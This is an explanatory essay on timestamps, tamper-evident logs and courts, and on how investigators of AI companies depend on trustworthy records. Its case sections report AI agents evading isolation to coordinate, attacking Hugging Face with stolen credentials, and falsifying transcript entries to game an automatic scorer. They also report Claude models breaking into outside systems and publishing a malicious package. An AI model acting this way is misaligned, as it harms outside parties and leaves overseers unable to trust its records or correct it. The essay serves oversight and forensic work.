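In 2033 the court checks T2 first. T2 uses an algorithm that is still secure, so the report, the laboratory's signature and T1 all existed in 2029. Nobody is known to have been able to forge T1 then, so T1 is probably genuine, which would mean the signed report existed in 2026. The archive adds T3 before T2 becomes unsafe, and so on for as long as anyone may need the report.

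If the archive had waited until 2032, T2 would prove only that the package existed a year after the forging method was published. The archive must also hash the report itself again with a better method if the old hash method begins to fail, because a new timestamp on the old hash would fit any other report with the same old hash.

The Internet Engineering Task Force published a standard format for such renewals, Evidence Record Syntax, in 2007. Renewal is also inexpensive, because an archive can put the hashes of a million files into a Merkle tree and renew them all with one timestamp on the root.

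For a file with a Content Credential, the archive can store the renewals separately, without changing the file. C2PA's design allows someone to replace the original timestamp later, but because T2 covers that timestamp, it would also make the replacement detectable. An ordinary C2PA validator wouldn't read the archive's separate record, so the court would need other software to check it.

The archive can renew a timestamp even if the laboratory has closed. But it must have the file, or at least a hash of it, before the old algorithm fails. If a witness signs a video of an accident in 2026 without a timestamp and shows it to no one until 2033, a timestamp added later cannot prove how old it is.

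## What would overseers of AI lose if records could not be trusted?

An archive can keep a signed record checkable for decades, but it can't fix a record that was unreliable when it arrived. In 2026, people who investigated AI companies worked mostly from files that the companies kept and selected. They had independent records only when somebody outside the company had run a test or suffered an attack.

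### Whose records investigators used in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

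The public can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. The remaining benchmark evidence suggests a speed-up of 1.9 times, but Bot Mutiny notes that other analyses of it give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader who wants a firmer figure has to rely on METR's judgement of documents the public can't see.

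This is a problem of secrecy rather than forgery, but cryptography could still help. For each redacted document, METR could have published a hash of the document combined with a secret random number, so that nobody could work out the contents by guessing. A court that later obtained the documents and the random numbers could confirm that the documents were the ones METR had seen. Neither METR's redaction notice nor Bot Mutiny's summary mentions anything like this.

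METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report rested on less evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say they relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, so they were assessing only Anthropic's description of its records. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. But examples missing from the public version of the risk report made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

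Anthropic investigated itself after its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In July it reported three incidents, which it had found by searching 141,006 test runs. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident while gathering files for METR. Anthropic wrote in September that it had since scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan. The summary of the September account mentions no signed logs or outside checkpoints, but METR has since agreed to carry out an eight-week investigation with wide access.

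The OpenAI case is the most troubling for anyone who relies on transcripts. In July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

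Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts the company supplied. OpenAI assured them the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign of redaction. But at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries, because agents had made the record show one command while running another. The false entries were aimed at an automatic scorer, not people, and those the researchers found were small, obvious tests. In describing their data, the researchers mention no signature or outside copy that would have exposed subtler changes.

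The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was in a better position because it ran its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs. The institute published its report in August, and Anthropic published its assessment in October.

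Regulators can also force companies to hand over records. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena can reach files that a visitor never sees, but the company still supplies them.

### What investigators could no longer do

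To reconstruct an incident, investigators must put events in order. The OpenAI transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and tested their method against 20 exact times that the company retrieved. They also looked for the action that had sent each of 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. Both methods assume that most entries are real. If agents or employees could rewrite entries freely, even a consistent sequence of events might be a careful forgery.

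Overseers would also find it harder to attribute an act to a particular model or person. The OpenAI agents chose their own names, and the researchers at first mistook one agent's name for a phase of a project. Some agents used stolen Hugging Face credentials, which presumably made their actions look like the account owner's. The researchers could still estimate that an internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest, because OpenAI's records linked each transcript to a model. If nobody could trust that link, a company could blame an experimental model it had already withdrawn, or an employee who had left.

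Records also make it possible to correct what a company says about itself. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had studied the transcripts more thoroughly and rerun the models from points within them. It concluded that Claude had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that the company had relied too heavily on Claude's statements about its beliefs. Anthropic published the transcript of the most serious incident, so outsiders can question the second explanation too.

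METR made a similar comparison using Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without trustworthy records, evaluators could only compare one company statement with another.

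Leaked documents would lose much of their value. Suppose an employee gives a journalist a transcript of a dangerous failure that a manager decided not to report. The company could say an AI wrote it. But if the company had been sending checkpoints of its log to outsiders, the employee could attach the few hashes that prove the entry belongs to the log. The journalist could then authenticate the transcript without the company's help.

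Many mail servers sign outgoing messages to help block spam and forged senders. The signatures stay on copies that leak, which unintentionally makes those copies verifiable. In 2022, security experts working with The Washington Post used them to authenticate thousands of emails from a drive said to hold data from Hunter Biden's laptop, though they couldn't verify most of the data. One of those experts, Matthew Green, had argued in 2020 that Google should publish its old signing keys so that people could again deny that stolen emails were real. The same objection applies to signed agent logs, which may contain customers' private conversations.

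Trustworthy records also help clear the falsely accused. Anyone can fabricate a conversation in which a company's chatbot gives deadly medical advice. The company can search its logs and report that no such conversation took place, but critics have little reason to believe a log the company controls. Clearing somebody usually takes better records than convicting them, because it requires evidence that no entries are missing. Anthropic's finding that Claude did not try to conceal its actions in the four incidents also depends on complete transcripts.

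### A disputed approval, with and without a witnessed log

Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to manage repairs. At 02:10 on 9 March, the agent closes valve 12, which cuts off a hospital's water. The first complaint arrives at 03:00. The agent's vendor later gives investigators a transcript in which the night operator approved closing valve 12. The operator says she approved closing valve 21 and that the vendor changed the transcript after the accident.

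First, suppose the agent's entries go into a tamper-evident log, and outside witnesses sign a checkpoint every ten minutes. The inquiry can then proceed as follows:

1. It obtains the 02:20 checkpoint from one of the witnesses instead of the vendor.
2. It asks the vendor for the approval entry and the hashes that connect the entry to the checkpoint.
3. It recalculates the checkpoint's hash from them.
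4. If the result matches, the entry already existed in this form at 02:20, 40 minutes before anybody complained. If it doesn't match, the vendor has not proved that its entry was in the log, and the inquiry can demand the one that was.

A match disproves the operator's claim that the vendor changed the entry after the accident. It doesn't prove that she approved valve 12, because the software could have recorded the wrong number at 02:10, or the agent could have falsified the entry. The inquiry still has to compare the entry with a record the vendor doesn't control, such as the water company's record of what appeared on her screen, but it only has to investigate a period of a few minutes.

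Without the log, the inquiry has a text file from the vendor and perhaps a screenshot from the operator, and either side could have fabricated its evidence in minutes. The date on the file proves little because anyone with access can change it. The valve's controller shows when valve 12 closed, but not what the operator saw. Engineers can rerun the agent, but it may behave differently, and a rerun can't show what a person clicked in March. The inquiry may have to decide which side seems more honest.

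Rough numbers give an idea of how much evidence has disappeared. Suppose the inquiry starts with even odds, and that a real approval would always appear in the transcript. Let q be the chance that the transcript would show the approval even if the operator had never given it:

```
chance that she approved valve 12 = 1 ÷ (1 + q)

no protection against later changes, q = 50%:      67%
only errors or falsehoods at the time, q = 5%:     95%
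```

The transcript might be word for word the same in both cases. Without the log, the transcript raises the inquiry's confidence only from 50% to 67%, which is a poor basis for dismissing somebody.

### How US courts decide whether evidence is genuine

If the operator sued, a US federal court would apply a fairly low standard to the transcript. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an exhibit is what the side offering it claims. That side can call a witness who knows the exhibit or show that the system that produced it gives accurate results. The jury then hears both sides and decides whether to believe the exhibit.

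Since 2017, Rule 902 has let a qualified person certify electronic records in writing instead of testifying in court. The rule covers records generated by an electronic system and data copied from a device. Experts usually verify copies by comparing hashes. A matching hash shows that the court's copy is identical to the vendor's file, but not that the vendor's file is unchanged since 02:10. An engineer's certificate could therefore help the vendor get an altered transcript admitted, unless the operator had grounds to challenge it.

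The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence has drafted two rules to address AI, and neither is in force. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence when no expert presents it. The side offering the evidence would have to show that the machine used sufficient data and reliable methods, and applied those methods reliably. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The public could comment on the draft from August 2025 until 16 February 2026, and under the normal timetable such a rule cannot take effect before December 2027.

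Rule 707 would matter if, for example, somebody used AI to estimate a car's speed from a video. Everyone may agree where the estimate came from but doubt its accuracy. The rule would help much less with a forged transcript, where the dispute is over what the system originally produced.

The other draft, Rule 901(c), deals with deepfakes. Anyone who claimed that AI had fabricated an exhibit would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The side offering the exhibit would then have to show that it was more likely genuine than not, a higher standard than the present one. In 2025 the committee decided to keep this draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment.

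The first step would protect courts from people who call every inconvenient recording a deepfake. But it would disadvantage the water company's operator, because any evidence of fabrication would probably be on the vendor's servers. A checkpoint from an outside witness would give her some initial evidence.

### AI-content detectors

Detectors for AI-written text make too many mistakes to settle a dispute on their own. The main detector in Visokay and colleagues' web study flagged 72% of AI text and 4.5% of older human pages. At those rates, a regulator using it to screen 1,000 complaints, 100 of them written by AI, would flag 72 of the AI complaints and about 40 of the 900 written by people. More than a third of the flagged complaints would be human work.

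Detection can be worse for images. The AI models that Tan and colleagues tested missed about 94% of the fakes from one strong generator, so investigators who treated "no AI detected" as proof of authenticity would accept nearly all of those fakes.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text couldn't settle the dispute over valve 12, because an AI writes most of a genuine agent transcript, just as it would a forged one. Detectors will also become less useful for ordinary documents as companies use AI to draft more of their reports, emails and minutes.

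### Sworn testimony and penalties

Testimony under oath works well when the witness remembers the event and fears the penalty for lying. In 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the company's driver-assistance system were genuine, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The California judge tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about the recordings under oath. This was sensible because Musk was in a good position to know what he had said.

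Anyone who falsifies records to obstruct a US federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. An executive who wants to alter a log usually needs help from engineers, any of whom could later testify against the executive. The FTC has demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, partly so that Congress can see METR's full report.

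But people can testify only about what they know. During the attack on Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI could have truthfully described what the agents were doing. Anthropic's July explanation was wrong even though the company appears to have believed it. An executive who swears to what an agent did overnight is often just repeating the log.

The threat of prison doesn't deter an AI agent from falsifying its own transcript. A company can be punished for careless record-keeping, which gives it a reason to protect its logs, but the penalty doesn't recover lost information. As agents do more work between human decisions, fewer events will have a human witness.

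### Access to the company's offices and data

Investigators on site can notice gaps in the records and ask for more. OpenAI first gave the METR and Redwood researchers about 285 transcripts, selected mainly by searching for signs of the attack. When the researchers pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had. Anthropic's fourth incident also came to light because the company was preparing files for outsiders.

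METR would like investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The researchers at OpenAI spoke to nine employees but could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack.

The company usually sets the terms of an inquiry. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events up to 13 July, although its agents broke further into the company's systems during the following week. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this.

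Investigators also have to consider whether companies will give them access again. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's reliance on good relationships with companies affected how it designed the exercise. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts and asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, but could not publish the answers. METR said at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

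A commenter on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* wants investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The commenter suggests requiring this by law after serious incidents if companies don't offer it voluntarily. Such powers would solve much of the access problem, but they wouldn't give investigators time to read everything.

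Most of the OpenAI transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to finish them. The researchers had six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

These agents made errors that the researchers sometimes didn't notice for a long time. One agent described a change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. The researchers saw no specific case of lying, but they could not rule it out. With more time on site, they could check more records by hand, but the volume of records will probably grow faster than the number of people who can read them.

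### Records from separate sources

Of these substitutes, corroboration protects best against a company that changes its own files. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which matches OpenAI's transcripts. In Anthropic's most serious incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. PyPI and the owners of those systems presumably have their own logs, so Anthropic could not have erased all evidence of the incident by deleting its transcript.

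This works only when an action affects somebody else's system. Most of the evidence on how fast Anthropic's research is moving, for example, never leaves the company. Outsiders can test the models it releases, but they can't measure the unreleased ones or see how much of the research AI did.

Records may also be less independent than they look. The METR and Redwood researchers matched agents' messages in one dataset with actions in another, but both datasets came from OpenAI. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the server that held the messages, and OpenAI copied them on 20 July. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy in any important way, but could not rule it out. If a company lets agents run its mail server, payment system and approval queue, an agent could use one set of stolen credentials to put the same false entry in all three.

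The speed of AI agents makes untrustworthy records harder to fix afterwards. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents found a general way to cheat on their test within four hours, then sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. If investigators start collecting outside copies only after somebody notices a problem, agents may already have had days to change the records, so the copying has to be automatic.
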